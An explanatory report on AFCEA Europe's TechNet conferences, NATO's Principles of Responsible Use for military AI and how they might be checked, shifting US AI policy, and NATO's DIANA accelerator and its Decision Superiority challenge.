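# AFCEA Europe, TechNet Europe and NATO's approach to military AI

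## What AFCEA Europe is and how to read what is said at its events

AFCEA Europe is the European office of AFCEA International, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, whose members use, buy and build military communications and information technology. It operates from Brussels and runs a series of conferences called TechNet. At these conferences, officers and officials from NATO, the European Union and national governments describe the technology they want, including artificial intelligence, and companies show what they can supply. AFCEA Europe does not set NATO policy, and what speakers announce at its events does not commit the alliance.

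NATO is an alliance of 32 countries, called allies, that decide by consensus. They do not vote, and a policy stands only if no ally objects. The alliance's own headquarters, commands and agencies, together called the NATO Enterprise, buy software and equipment for their own use. Most of the alliance's military strength is in national forces, which buy their own. So when NATO headquarters adopts an AI system, that does not mean that national forces have adopted it too. Even if two allies each buy a good system, the two systems may be unable to exchange data. Officials use the term "interoperability" for the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange information and act together.

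### History, members and money

The association dates from 1946 and came to Europe with the American military. By AFCEA's own account, US forces serving with NATO and American headquarters founded the first European chapters, in Paris in 1952 and London in 1954, and five more by 1977. American companies later wanted a meeting place in Brussels, and a symposium that began there as a chapter activity in 1979 grew into an exhibition intended mainly to improve NATO's command and communications networks. The Brussels office followed in 1982. Wood's *Europe Gathers Forces for the Future*, an old column in the association's magazine, gives 1980, but AFCEA (2016) repeats the later date in its anniversary history.

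The office was close to NATO from the start. Diedrichsen recalled in *AFCEA Europe Office Early Days* that it shared a commercial building with the NATO agency then managing the alliance's communications system. Diedrichsen joined that agency in 1985 and, as a volunteer, also directed the technical programme of AFCEA Europe's annual symposium. In 2014 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the NATO Enterprise's information technology, combined its own industry conference with TechNet International. NCIA's *NATO C4ISR Industry Conference and TechNet International 2014* (2013) described the arrangement as "truly joint". NCIA has since merged its other conferences into an event of its own, according to its *NATO Edge 24*, so NATO no longer depends on AFCEA for a place to meet suppliers.

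People still move between NATO and AFCEA. Massimo Esposito, a retired Italian rear admiral, became general manager of AFCEA Europe in September 2024 after three years working on new technologies at NATO headquarters, according to AFCEA's *Rear Adm. Massimo Esposito (Ret.) Italian Navy*. In June 2024, NCIA's chief of acquisition, Jennifer Upton, spoke at TechNet International on how to do business with NATO, according to NCIA (2024).

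AFCEA's *Europe* page lists about 3,000 people and about 300 corporations as European members, in 35 chapters across 21 countries. In *Europe Adds a Continental Flavor to AFCEA Activities*, Howell (2002), then general manager, counted 4,000 members and 200 companies, so the number of individuals per company has fallen from twenty to about ten. He also complained that TechNet Europe was getting harder to promote as other groups set up events.

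GovEvents' *AFCEA International* lists the association under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations. NCIA's *NCI Agency and AFCEA renew Strategic Cooperation Arrangement* calls it non-profit and "non-lobbying". Both descriptions can be true, because a trade association can serve companies by giving them access to relevant officials without lobbying governments itself.

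Serving military, government, NATO and EU staff could attend the 2026 Berlin conference free, while AFCEA members paid €999 and everyone else €1,210, according to GovEvents' *TechNet Europe 2026* listing. Companies can also buy exhibition space and sponsorship. In AFCEA Europe's 2026 price list, a member company pays €4,950 for an exhibition package with six square metres of floor, €10,400 for gold sponsorship and €18,025 per event to be a "sustaining partner". Partners get a meeting with a speaker or VIP of their choice, and AFCEA Europe considers their ideas for the programme. At Berlin, a single company could also sponsor the conference dinner for €18,335 and have the event's VIPs at its table.

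Some of the money buys a place in the programme. For €10,500, a member company can lead a 45-minute panel, choosing up to four speakers and proposing a topic for AFCEA's approval. Most other packages only let a company submit an abstract, which the organisers may reject. For TechNet International 2026, though, AFCEA Europe guaranteed a speaking role only to sponsors and exhibitors whose abstracts it selected. The rule was presumably meant for companies, since officials also spoke. Readers of any TechNet programme should therefore check whether a session is an official's talk, a company's selected abstract or a panel that a company has bought.

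### The three TechNet conferences

News reports and company announcements often say just "TechNet", and AFCEA Europe runs three conferences under that name for somewhat different audiences.

TechNet Europe takes place every autumn, normally in a European capital, with the local AFCEA chapter as partner and usually with the host country's defence minister as patron, according to AFCEA Europe's *Advancing Collective Security*, the page for the 2026 edition. Showsbee, a trade-show directory, also lists editions outside capitals, in Rotterdam in 2016 and Sorrento in 2018. The 2025 edition was in Rome on 1 and 2 October, under the patronage of the Italian defence ministry, and the 2026 edition in Berlin on 15 and 16 September. A minister's patronage gives the event standing and helps to bring in national officials, but it does not make the talks government policy.

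TechNet International is an early-summer event in Brussels, close to NATO headquarters and the EU institutions, that focuses on new technology. *Redefining Defence in the Digital Age*, AFCEA Europe's page for the 2026 edition on 9 and 10 June, promised debate "on neutral ground". That description is fair with respect to NATO, the EU and individual governments, since none of them owns the event, but it fits less well with respect to buyers and sellers. The same page advertised a session for the following day on data-centric security, which attaches protection to each piece of data so that access rules travel with it. Infodas, a security company, and other firms in the field organised that session with AFCEA Europe's support.

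TechNet Transatlantic is the newest of the three and the most American. AFCEA Europe started it in 2023 and organises it with the association's chapters on US bases in Europe. GovEvents names the Stuttgart, Kaiserslautern and Wiesbaden chapters, and lists the fourth edition for 1 and 2 December 2026 in Frankfurt. AI has not been prominent there. The six reports listed in AFCEA's *TechNet Transatlantic 2025 Coverage* (2025) cover digital transformation, network modernisation, deterrence, small drones and Finland's progress within NATO, and none mentions AI in its headline or summary.

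### What speakers said about AI

At Berlin in September 2026, AI was again one subject among several. AFCEA's *TechNet Europe 2026 Coverage* (2026) lists and briefly summarises the six reports published by its magazine, SIGNAL. Five cover Sweden's rebuilding of its total defence, Dutch plans for "information readiness", a German cyber officer's case for thinking about consequences instead of effects, a proposal for a new balance in deterrence, and NATO's attempts to track hybrid attacks, which fall short of open war. The sixth gives a German view of what industry and research must provide for "military readiness in the AI era". According to its summary, companies and universities must address "four primary pillars" if Germany is to be ready for the modern battlefield. The summary does not name the pillars, so we can conclude only that a German speaker presented readiness for AI as something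 the armed forces need outsiders to help build.

A few days earlier, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber command, had been more specific. He told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the military was evaluating 30 AI tools for faster decisions on the battlefield. He hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full implementation in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Daum too was an official describing his own programme, but he gave a number and two dates, so by the middle of 2027 anyone can ask whether the prototype exists.

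Nathan Anderson made the most forceful call for speed, at TechNet International on 10 June 2026. He argued that military AI is in a race and that armed forces must "pivot to a wartime footing where cycle times, adoption rates are key variables", as reported in AFCEA's *NATO and EDA Eye 2030 Deadline for Cloud, AI and Emerging Technology* (2026). Cycle time here is roughly the time from a need to working software, and from one version to the next. To shorten it, Anderson wanted developers to work beside users in small teams that grow and shrink with the problem. He wanted contracts to specify the desired outcome, and buyers to expect software to keep changing after delivery because it "is never done". He also wanted consistent AI education for the workforce.

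His most concrete proposal concerned security accreditation, the process by which an authority clears software to run on a military network. NATO does this at fixed intervals. To speed it up, Anderson proposed letting new software inherit the clearance it has already earned elsewhere, then monitoring it continuously and automatically against the rules. That would remove a source of delay, but it would also make the first clearance matter more, since any mistake in it would be inherited too. Faster accreditation would not help establish whether an AI model's outputs are good enough to act on, because accreditation covers only whether a program is safe to connect.

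Anderson is digital policy adviser at the US Mission to NATO, which is the American delegation. When he urges a wartime footing, he is making the case for one ally out of 32, although SIGNAL's headline refers to NATO and its summary to "NATO and EDA leaders". His position becomes NATO policy only if the other 31 allies agree.

The other organisation in that headline is the European Defence Agency, an EU body. Its deputy chief executive, Anders Sjöborg, spoke the day before Anderson and gave a different reason for moving quickly. He said Europe cannot take full responsibility for its own defence unless it masters AI, cloud and quantum computing "on our own". American and EU officials can thus agree that adoption must go faster while wanting different suppliers to benefit.

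A year earlier, the subject at TechNet International 2025 had been research. Captain Salvatore Calabro of the Italian Navy, who heads a branch in the office of NATO's chief scientist, spoke on the second day, 5 June. In AFCEA's *NATO Invests in AI and Quantum Research* (2025), he described work in NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which lets scientists from the allied countries do research together. His examples were sensors that use AI to detect camouflage and deception, machine learning that takes a vehicle design from concept to detail, and a software tool from NATO's maritime research centre that picks out suspicious behaviour at sea. He also presented a study, begun in January 2025, of virtual and augmented reality for planning operations over three-dimensional maps. He said such tools can improve planning "without replacing military planners".

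All of these are research projects or uses that Calabro thought possible. The report of his talk contains no error rates, no comparison with people doing the same work, and no information on whether any force uses the tools. For example, whether the maritime tool is useful depends on how many innocent ships it flags as suspicious, and the report does not give that figure.

### Weighing a conference talk

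Talks like these are good evidence of what officials want, because speakers at a TechNet are addressing potential suppliers and have every reason to be clear about what they would like to buy. Readers can also infer from their requests what NATO lacks, which is useful because organisations seldom advertise it. If an adviser calls for quicker accreditation and for contracts that allow constant updates, NATO probably has too little of either at present.

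They are much weaker evidence that anything works. The same SIGNAL article mentions "record-breaking adoption and integration rates" for Maven Smart System NATO, the AI-enabled command software that NATO acquired from the American company Palantir in 2025. The claim comes from Colonel Arnel David, who directs the task force responsible for the software, and the article gives neither the rates nor the previous record. David may well be right, but adoption measures how many people have a tool, and they can have it without making better decisions.

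Admissions deserve more trust than boasts because the speaker gains less from them. For example, Sjöborg said that the EU and NATO "still have a long way to align more effectively". Part of his agency's job is to avoid duplication between the two, so he was publicly admitting that much of that work remains.

The event reports appear in SIGNAL, AFCEA's official publication. AFCEA's leadership list shows that its vice president for marketing and communications is also the magazine's associate publisher. Sponsors and exhibitors get the magazine's lowest advertising rates, and for $6,500 one company can put its logo and a short text into the summary sent to all registered attendees after each day. The reports seem a fair guide to what people said on stage, and these ties are no reason to doubt the quotations. They are more likely to affect what the reports leave out. Neither the report on Anderson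 and Sjöborg nor the one on Calabro quotes a critic, an independent tester or a soldier who has used the software.

The two reports also don't name the Principles of Responsible Use, the six principles for AI in defence that the allies endorsed in 2021, and neither do any of the 18 headlines and summaries in AFCEA's coverage of Berlin 2026, Frankfurt 2025 and Brussels 2025. The closest is a headline in AFCEA's *TechNet International 2025 Coverage* (2025), drawn from the war in Ukraine, that algorithms "cannot replace mission-driven humans". The principles' absence from a short magazine article is weak evidence, because a speaker may have raised them and the reporter left them out, or everyone in the room may have taken them for granted. Still, an event with many suppliers is a natural place to tell companies that their products must meet a standard, but in the published reports officials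 mainly ask those companies for speed.

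## Judging a military AI system by NATO's six principles

The Principles of Responsible Use come from NATO's first AI strategy, which the allies' defence ministers agreed on 21 October 2021. NATO (2021) presented the strategy as a way to apply AI to defence "in a protected and ethical way". Its four aims are to encourage responsible use, speed up adoption, protect the allies' own AI, and guard against malicious use by others. Since then, NATO's AI policy has had to balance caution against faster adoption.

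NATO has published only a summary of the strategy, and neither the summary nor the announcement explains why. The full text probably discusses weaknesses that the allies would rather not make public, though that is a guess. *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Kaushik, 2021) pointed out a month later that the full strategy was unavailable. If the full text contains more detail on how to apply the principles, outsiders cannot hold anyone to that detail.

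### From principles to questions

In the summary, NATO and the allies commit to following six principles throughout the life of any AI application they develop or consider deploying. The principles are worded generally, so to judge a particular system, a reviewer has to turn each one into a question and ask for a record that would answer it. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) lists several suitable kinds of record that the Pentagon already uses, including data cards, which trace where data came from, and model cards, which set out a model's limitations. The requirements in the table below are NATO's, but the questions and records are only suggestions.

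| Principle | What NATO requires | A reviewer's question | A record that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, as applicable | Has a lawyer examined this use, in this kind of operation? | A signed legal review, with any conditions |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Who decides whether to act on an output, and how long do they have? | Named roles in the operating instructions and a log of decisions |
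| Explainability and traceability | Applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with verification by NATO or a nation | Can someone reconstruct how the system produced a given output? | Data card, model card, software version and stored inputs |
| Reliability | Explicit, well-defined use cases, and testing within them across the whole life cycle | How often is the system wrong at this task, in these conditions? | A test report with error rates, and monitoring results after deployment |
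| Governability | Appropriate human-machine interaction, and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Who can stop it, and have they ever tried? | Results of a shutdown drill and a log of incidents |
| Bias mitigation | Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in development, use and data | Where, or for whom, does it fail more often than usual? | Error rates broken down by group, region, season and sensor |

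Explainability is the hardest of these to document. Stored inputs and version numbers let an investigator reproduce an output, but they may not show why the model produced it. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a slide deck by an adviser at NATO headquarters, lists "Still a black box" among the technology's main challenges.

### An invented example: finding vehicles in images

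This example uses an invented tool and invented numbers, but the task is realistic because NATO was piloting AI for imagery analysis in 2023. The tool scans 10,000 images, of which 100 show a military vehicle. It finds 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 images, producing 495 false alerts. An analyst receives 590 alerts, of which only 95, or about 16%, are correct.

The supplier could truthfully advertise the tool as 95% accurate, because it sorts 9,500 of the 10,000 images correctly. A program that never raised an alert would score 99% and find no vehicles. Most of the tool's alerts are wrong because vehicles are rare. With 99 empty images for every image of a vehicle, even a small error rate on the empty ones produces far more false alerts than true ones. If half the images had shown vehicles, the same error rates would have made 95% of alerts correct. Testing the tool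 on a balanced set of images would therefore be very misleading about how far to trust an alert in the field, which is a good reason for NATO to tie reliability to a well-defined use.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on how the tool's output is used. The tool may be excellent as a filter. If an analyst needs 30 seconds per image, it cuts the work from 83 hours to about five, but misses five vehicles. Using its output as a list of targets would be disastrous, because about five in six entries would be wrong.

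An analyst placed between the alert and any attack may be responsible on paper but have too little time to exercise judgment. If the analyst has one hour to go through all 590 alerts, that leaves about six seconds for each, enough for little more than a glance and a guess. The analyst may accept alerts because checking them takes too long, or dismiss real vehicles after a long run of false alarms. To judge whether a system meets the principle of human responsibility, a reviewer should therefore look at the time available per alert and how well analysts using the tool separate true alerts from false ones, not just whether a human is present.

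If detection falls to 70% in snow, perhaps because the training images contained little of it, the tool misses 30 vehicles in 100 instead of five. An average could hide this drop, because overall detection would still be 92.5% if a tenth of the vehicles in the test stood in snow. A commander who saw only that figure might take a screen showing no vehicles in winter as evidence that a road was empty.

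This is bias in the statistical sense, an error that falls systematically on certain conditions. NATO's summary gives gender, ethnicity and personal attributes as examples, but the principle covers "any unintended bias" in data sets, so it also applies to errors in snow. The same check could reveal that the tool mistakes one region's farm machinery for military vehicles, which would put civilians there at greater risk. The remedy for the snow errors might be more winter images or an order to stop relying on the tool when it snows. Either way, someone has to notice the problem after deployment, and *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) treats meaningful monitoring as crucial to reliability.

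### The certification standard

NATO set out to make the principles checkable. On 13 October 2022, defence ministers agreed to create the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. NATO announced that the Board would first develop a certification standard for responsible AI, with quality controls and measures to reduce risk. The Board met on 7 February 2023 to begin the work. NATO (2023) promised "concrete checks and balances" and expected the Board to finish the standard by the end of that year.

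Each ally nominates one member of the Board, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. The Board's published remit outlines a process standard, which would govern how teams develop and review AI but would not necessarily set a minimum score. For example, the makers of the vehicle tool might have to test it in snow and record the result, but not reach a particular detection rate. Within the NATO Enterprise, AI project leaders would periodically assess their own work against the principles, and staff would ensure compliance with the standard "once issued". NATO made the Board's tools voluntary for national forces.

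As of December 2026, almost three years after the deadline, no finished standard appears to be public. Nguyen's slides of May 2024 describe the Board's job as turning the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits, but list no completed standard among NATO's milestones. Some work evidently continued, since Brooks mentioned a jointly developed NATO version of the American toolkit in August 2024. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said in an interview that year that the Board gave guidance, set limits and helped allies exchange information, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*.

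There seems to be no public account of what the Board has done since then, or of any project it approved, changed or stopped. NATO may have a good internal standard, but the Board's first stated aim was to build trust with the public, innovators and users, and a standard they cannot read can do little to build that trust.

In July 2024 the allies revised the strategy. The summary that NATO published mentions neither the Board nor its promised standard. It lists nine desired outcomes:

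- more uses of AI in the NATO Enterprise that follow the principles
- measurable steps to build AI into allied forces through NATO's defence planning
- a workforce ready for AI
- standards, assessment templates and review processes for responsible adoption
- a better understanding of AI and its risks
- the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI
- growing interoperability between all the alliance's AI systems
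- more influence over international norms
- measures for dealing with AI's convergence with other new technologies

The summary calls for measurable steps only in its outcome on building AI into allied forces. For responsible adoption, it calls for "a growing range" of tools but sets no date, and one new template would arguably meet that goal.

Shared testing is the most promising item for anyone who has to judge a system. NATO calls this testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. The plan would draw on the test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for young companies. Many allies could then use the results of one good winter trial of the vehicle tool instead of relying on the supplier's figures. But in mid-2024 NATO acknowledged that it still needed a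 better understanding of what testers, laboratories and certification bodies existed.

The revision also called for NATO to use generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". This makes the reliability principle harder to apply. A vehicle detector has one task, but staff can ask a language model to translate a report, summarise intelligence or propose a plan, and its error rate on translation is little help in judging its plans. NATO recognised the difference between narrow and multi-purpose models but did not change the six principles. To apply them, a reviewer would have to assess each use of a general model separately.

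### Who enforces the principles

The principles are a political commitment, and the public summary names no inspector or penalty. NATO describes them as a "baseline for Allies" that does not affect or supersede existing obligations. Lawfulness is a partial exception because humanitarian law already binds the allies. The other principles depend on national ministries to apply them and, inside the NATO Enterprise, largely on self-assessment by project leaders.

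There is a good case for flexible principles. The same text has to cover a program that schedules lorries and one that helps to intercept missiles, and any single accuracy threshold would be wrong for at least one of them. General wording also makes consensus easier, since some allies already had their own principles. The United States adopted five in February 2020, and NATO's passages on reliability and governability closely resemble the American ones. Delay can also be dangerous if it leaves forces without a tool that would have warned them of an attack. Under its remit, the Board is not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adoption.

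Principles may also help with recruitment and suppliers. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed senior officials in Brussels and found them concerned about NATO's reputation among technology firms. The concern was prompted by an October 2022 pledge from Boston Dynamics and other robot makers not to weaponise their products. A public commitment to responsible use gives such companies some reassurance even without enforcement, although a sceptical engineer would presumably want to see it applied.

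Kaushik objected that expressions such as "judgment and care" needed explaining, and that the summary did not mention lethal autonomous weapons. The first complaint is easy to confirm, since three of the six principles rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". The general wording would matter much less if a detailed standard supplemented it. There is no public one, so each state fills in the detail for itself.

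Some do so fairly openly. Britain's Ministry of Defence set up a panel in 2021 to advise on and challenge its approach to AI ethics, and describes the panel's work in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). But allies started from different positions. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, compared public documents shortly before ministers agreed the NATO strategy. France had the most developed position of the European allies in the study, Britain and Canada had emerging ones, and Germany and the Netherlands had barely begun. Stanley-Lockman found more agreement than disagreement, but warned that allies might field systems under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement. A country with stricter limits might contribute less to an operation, and its partners might then feel they were carrying more of the risk.

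*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) applies this to weapons. If two allies share an autonomous kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, one may permit a lethal action that the other forbids. When the system moves too fast for people to review the action, it is unclear whose rule applies and who is responsible for the result. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. This would expose a disagreement while governments still have time to discuss it, but they would still have to settle which threshold prevails.

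### People as the weak point

The principles rely heavily on human judgement, which can itself be compromised. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) is a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in partnership with the office of NATO's chief scientist. Kunertova examined how an enemy might attack military AI through its data, algorithms or computing power, and concluded that people are more vulnerable than any of these. They fall for phishing and other deception, have cognitive biases, and may lose skills as they hand tasks to machines. Faster systems add to the danger by leaving less time to think, and large amounts of poor data can leave a commander understanding the situation less well than before.

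Kunertova drew on public documents and expert interviews, tested the resulting assumptions at one closed workshop in Washington, and then wrote future scenarios. These methods are good for finding ways a system might fail, including some that a software test would miss. They cannot show how often people fail, or whether people fail more often than sensors or data links. To find that out, researchers would need to give trained analysts the same task under different time limits, with and without the tool, and compare the damage from deceiving the analysts with the damage from corrupting the data. Experts invited to one workshop may also agree because they have read the same literature. Still, the finding is plausible, and the example of the analyst with six seconds per alert suggests how the problem could arise without an enemy.

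Two of the recommendations are in tension with the principles. Kunertova advises NATO to delegate command authority in advance for situations that leave no time to consult. That could prevent paralysis, but human responsibility would depend on decisions leaders made before they knew the facts. The report also recommends hiding sensitive AI systems in a "black box" that adversaries cannot explain, while preserving accountability inside NATO. Some secrecy is necessary, but it makes independent checks inside the alliance more important because nobody outside can carry them out.

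### Has Washington left the consensus?

The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS, 2026), a think tank in Estonia, argues that the shared basis of the strategy has weakened. It says Europeans assumed that American policy would stay within the agreed principles and that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would continue to comply with them. It argues that the second Trump administration "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy", citing the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 and a presidential memorandum of June 2026.

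The Pentagon strategy largely supports this. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, uses it to tell staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The department wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not in statute. Contracts must permit "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful military applications through their own policies.

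The strategy calls for the removal of "blockers" in a passage that mentions testing and certification. The grammar makes it unclear whether testing is itself a blocker or something that blockers delay, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is a blocker. The strategy discusses "responsible AI" in a separate passage, although Defense One (2026) counted it among the blockers. That separate passage rejects "utopian idealism" and addresses ideological bias and suppliers' restrictions. It does not mention error rates, human oversight or switching a system off.

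The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) fits the ICDS argument less well. It orders faster adoption, but it also requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law, and it holds commanders accountable. It orders standard testing methods within 120 days and an updated directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which comes close to NATO's governability. Four of NATO's six principles have clear counterparts in the memorandum. It has no clear counterpart to explainability, and it addresses bias mainly as ideology, which would not cover a detector that fails in snow.

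*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The older American principles survive in some form. Tradewind AI, the website that hosts the Pentagon's self-assessment toolkit, has a version called the AI Assurance Toolkit, presumably the newer one, that still tests projects against the department's "AI Ethical Principles". It is offered as help with risks only, whereas the version called the Responsible AI Toolkit was offered as help with "potential risks and ethical considerations".

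The White House defends the change by arguing that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy and became dependent on single suppliers, while competitors deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can protect soldiers and make attacks precise enough to spare civilians. The Pentagon adds that commercial models now improve so quickly that forces using old ones will fall behind. These are serious arguments, because an ally that tests for too long could lose a war and fail to protect its people. But they support faster testing better than they support less testing, because each new model also brings new errors.

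ICDS is therefore right about American priorities, but the United States has not dropped the principles entirely, and neither document mentions NATO. The two sides differ mainly in how much evidence they want before deploying a system. A European ministry that buys American AI would do better to write the tests and records it needs into the contract than to assume that the seller has tested the system to the ministry's standard.

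## How a company gets from application to military use through DIANA

Many companies that build useful AI have never sold anything to a defence ministry. NATO created the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, or DIANA, to find such companies, help them adapt and test their products, and introduce them to military buyers. It concentrates on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. According to The Next Web (2025), it does so because civilian markets move faster than military ones, and a start-up that can survive on civilian sales is more likely to succeed in defence too.

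Allied leaders endorsed the idea of DIANA in June 2021, and it became a NATO body on 1 July 2023. David van Weel, the NATO official who oversaw its creation, wanted it "at a reasonable distance from NATO headquarters" and the politics there, according to Defence Procurement International's *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?*. The distance is only partial, because every ally has a seat on the board that sets DIANA's priorities and pays by the same formula as for NATO's common budgets. DIANA's accounts, published with NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), show a budget of €30 million for 2024 and a request to allies for €50 million for 2025.

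These are small sums for a military alliance. According to NATO (2026), allies at the Ankara summit in July 2026 announced procurement deals worth more than €50 billion, a thousand times what DIANA requested for 2025. DIANA can pay for workshops and tests, but it cannot be a major customer, so a company that completes the programme still needs a ministry or a NATO command to buy its product.

### From application to Mission Track

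Each year DIANA publishes challenges, descriptions of military problems that companies might solve. Its charter allows a challenge only if several allies, or NATO itself, have strong potential to adopt the results. NATO listed ten challenges for 2026, including uncrewed systems and "data assisted decision making". Applicants must have their headquarters and main place of business in a NATO country, according to EnSpire Oxford's *NATO Defence Innovation Accelerator (DIANA) 2027 cohort*.

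Each company DIANA selects receives €100,000 and enters a six-month programme. According to Science|Business, the programme includes lectures, workshops, networking and mentoring. Each company is assigned to one of 16 accelerator sites, which are local organisations that run the programme for DIANA. The site is sometimes far from the company's home; HonuWorx, a Scottish maker of underwater robots, went to one in Nova Scotia. Companies can also use more than 200 test centres across the alliance and apply for extra money for testing.

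The programme requires a lot of time from a small firm. DIANA told its auditors that it expects companies to spend the €100,000 mainly on taking part, and that it can exclude those that do not. At the end, each company reports on its own progress, including how mature its technology has become and whether it can sell.

Most companies do not reach the next stage, which DIANA used to call Phase 2 and now calls Mission Track. It lasts five to seven months and offers up to €300,000 more. DIANA opened it to companies that show "strong defence interest" and fit allied needs (NATO DIANA, 2026). A company with excellent technology but no interested military user could therefore fail at this point.

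| Cohort | Proposals | Entered the programme | Reached the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from the 2023 call | – | 44 | 10 (23%) |
| 2025 | over 2,600 | 72 (just under 3%) | 14 (19%) |
| 2026 | over 3,600 | 150 (about 4%) | 15 (10%) |

The 2026 figures come from NATO DIANA (2026) and the 2025 figures from NATO DIANA (2025), but other counts for 2025 differ slightly. The auditors found 74 first-stage grant agreements, DIANA's accounts and Science|Business give 73 companies, and DIANA's later announcement gives 72. Companies may have dropped out one at a time, but none of these sources explains the difference. That announcement's web address refers to 15 second-stage companies, while its text names 14, so one may have withdrawn late.

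Between its first and third cohorts, DIANA more than tripled the number of companies it admitted but added only five places at the second stage, so entry has become easier but a smaller share of companies can advance. At the advertised rates, the 2026 cohort would cost €15 million in first-stage grants and €4.5 million in Mission Track funding. DIANA would therefore spend most of this grant money trying out many companies. That makes sense if nobody can tell in advance which products will work, but less sense if the main obstacle is finding a buyer.

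NATO DIANA (2026) opened six challenges for its 2027 cohort in June and closed them on 3 July. The challenges include uncrewed systems and data processing for surveillance. DIANA had apparently not named the companies by early December 2026, but this does not suggest a delay, because it announced the previous cohort on 10 December. The programme begins in January.

### How an ally can buy

A defence ministry that likes a product normally has to hold a competition before buying it. DIANA's Rapid Adoption Service avoids a second competition by relying on the one the company has already won. An ally and DIANA agree on a specification and set up an "opt-in programme". DIANA then awards a research or prototype contract on the ally's behalf. If the prototype works, the ally can then buy the product in quantity without inviting other bids. Other allies can join the same programme. Five such programmes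 existed soon after the 2025 summit, according to Brainport Eindhoven's *DIANA aims to convert European innovations into military capability*.

This should save months, but the original competition was for a broad challenge, and the later purchase may be for something quite specific. A rival that did not answer the original call cannot bid, even if its product is better or cheaper. The problem is worse for AI, because the best product when the call opened may be out of date when the ally is ready to buy. An ally could limit the risk by comparing the prototype with current alternatives before placing a large order, even if the rules do not require it.

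### The Decision Superiority challenge

The clearest AI case is Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters, a challenge that DIANA ran outside its annual programme. It launched on 20 April 2026, and companies had about two weeks to apply (NATO DIANA, 2026). DIANA wanted software for planning, wargaming and targeting that could connect to command systems already in use, including Maven Smart System NATO.

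*DIANA's Decision Superiority for NATO Warfighters Challenge* restricted the call to products at technology readiness level 7 or above. The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real operations. At level 7, a prototype close to the final product has worked in a realistic operating environment. This is weaker assurance for AI than it sounds, because a summer exercise would not reveal the hypothetical vehicle detector's trouble with snow.

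NATO DIANA (2026) named ten winners in July. Lackey (2026), in *Onebrief Selected for NATO’s Decision Superiority Challenge*, says there were more than 400 applicants, so fewer than one in 40 succeeded. Lackey is chief operating officer of Onebrief, one of the ten. DIANA's list does not give the winners' home countries, but at least two, Onebrief and Picogrid, are American.

Each company receives €100,000 for six months of work. In the first two months it works with NATO staff to define a use for its product, finds out what security accreditation would involve, and pitches to NATO commands. It then connects the product to a cloud environment that simulates the command software, and demonstrates the product. The €100,000 also has to cover a cloud provider's bill. If a NATO command or an ally wants the product, DIANA can award contracts for prototypes and then production without holding another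 competition.

Colonel Arnel David, whose task force runs Maven for NATO, said this was the first time the operational community and its warfighters had worked directly with DIANA and the companies. He meant it as praise, but it also suggests that DIANA's earlier companies had less contact with the people who would use their products, at least in NATO's own commands.

Neither the call's published selection criteria nor its challenge statement names NATO's six principles. The criteria cover technical merit, maturity, integration, military relevance and commercial prospects. The challenge statement does not mention the principles even though it requests help with "target identification, prioritisation, asset-tasking, and engagement decision support". Some of the same ideas do appear in an illustrative scenario, in which analysts check where data came from and how reliable it is, and the software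 requests authorisation, under the rules of engagement, before anyone attacks a drone. That amounts to a human decision, but the scenario does not specify how long the person would have to make it.

The scenario in NATO DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026) also shows why error rates matter. Radar picks up an unidentified drone near a civilian airport, and the software calculates "with high probability" that it is an enemy attack drone. Attack drones are presumably rare there, so most alerts could be false, as with the vehicle detector. A false alarm could lead someone to open fire beside the airport. Applicants had to give evidence of maturity, which might include error rates, but the published criteria don't include them.

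NATO can still ask for them later, since DIANA describes the possible follow-on contracts as a chance for longer use and validation. The demonstrations were due by December 2026, and no results appear to be public yet. Even a successful demonstration in a simulated environment would mainly show that the software connects properly and that staff find it useful. To learn how often the software mistakes a hobbyist's drone for a weapon, NATO would need to test it on real sensor data the company had not seen.

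### Results so far

DIANA's results can be judged by how far companies get through four stages: selection, a prototype or trial, a contract to supply in quantity, and regular use by forces. DIANA has selected about 270 companies in the three annual cohorts. Four contracts give an idea of how far the more successful companies have got.

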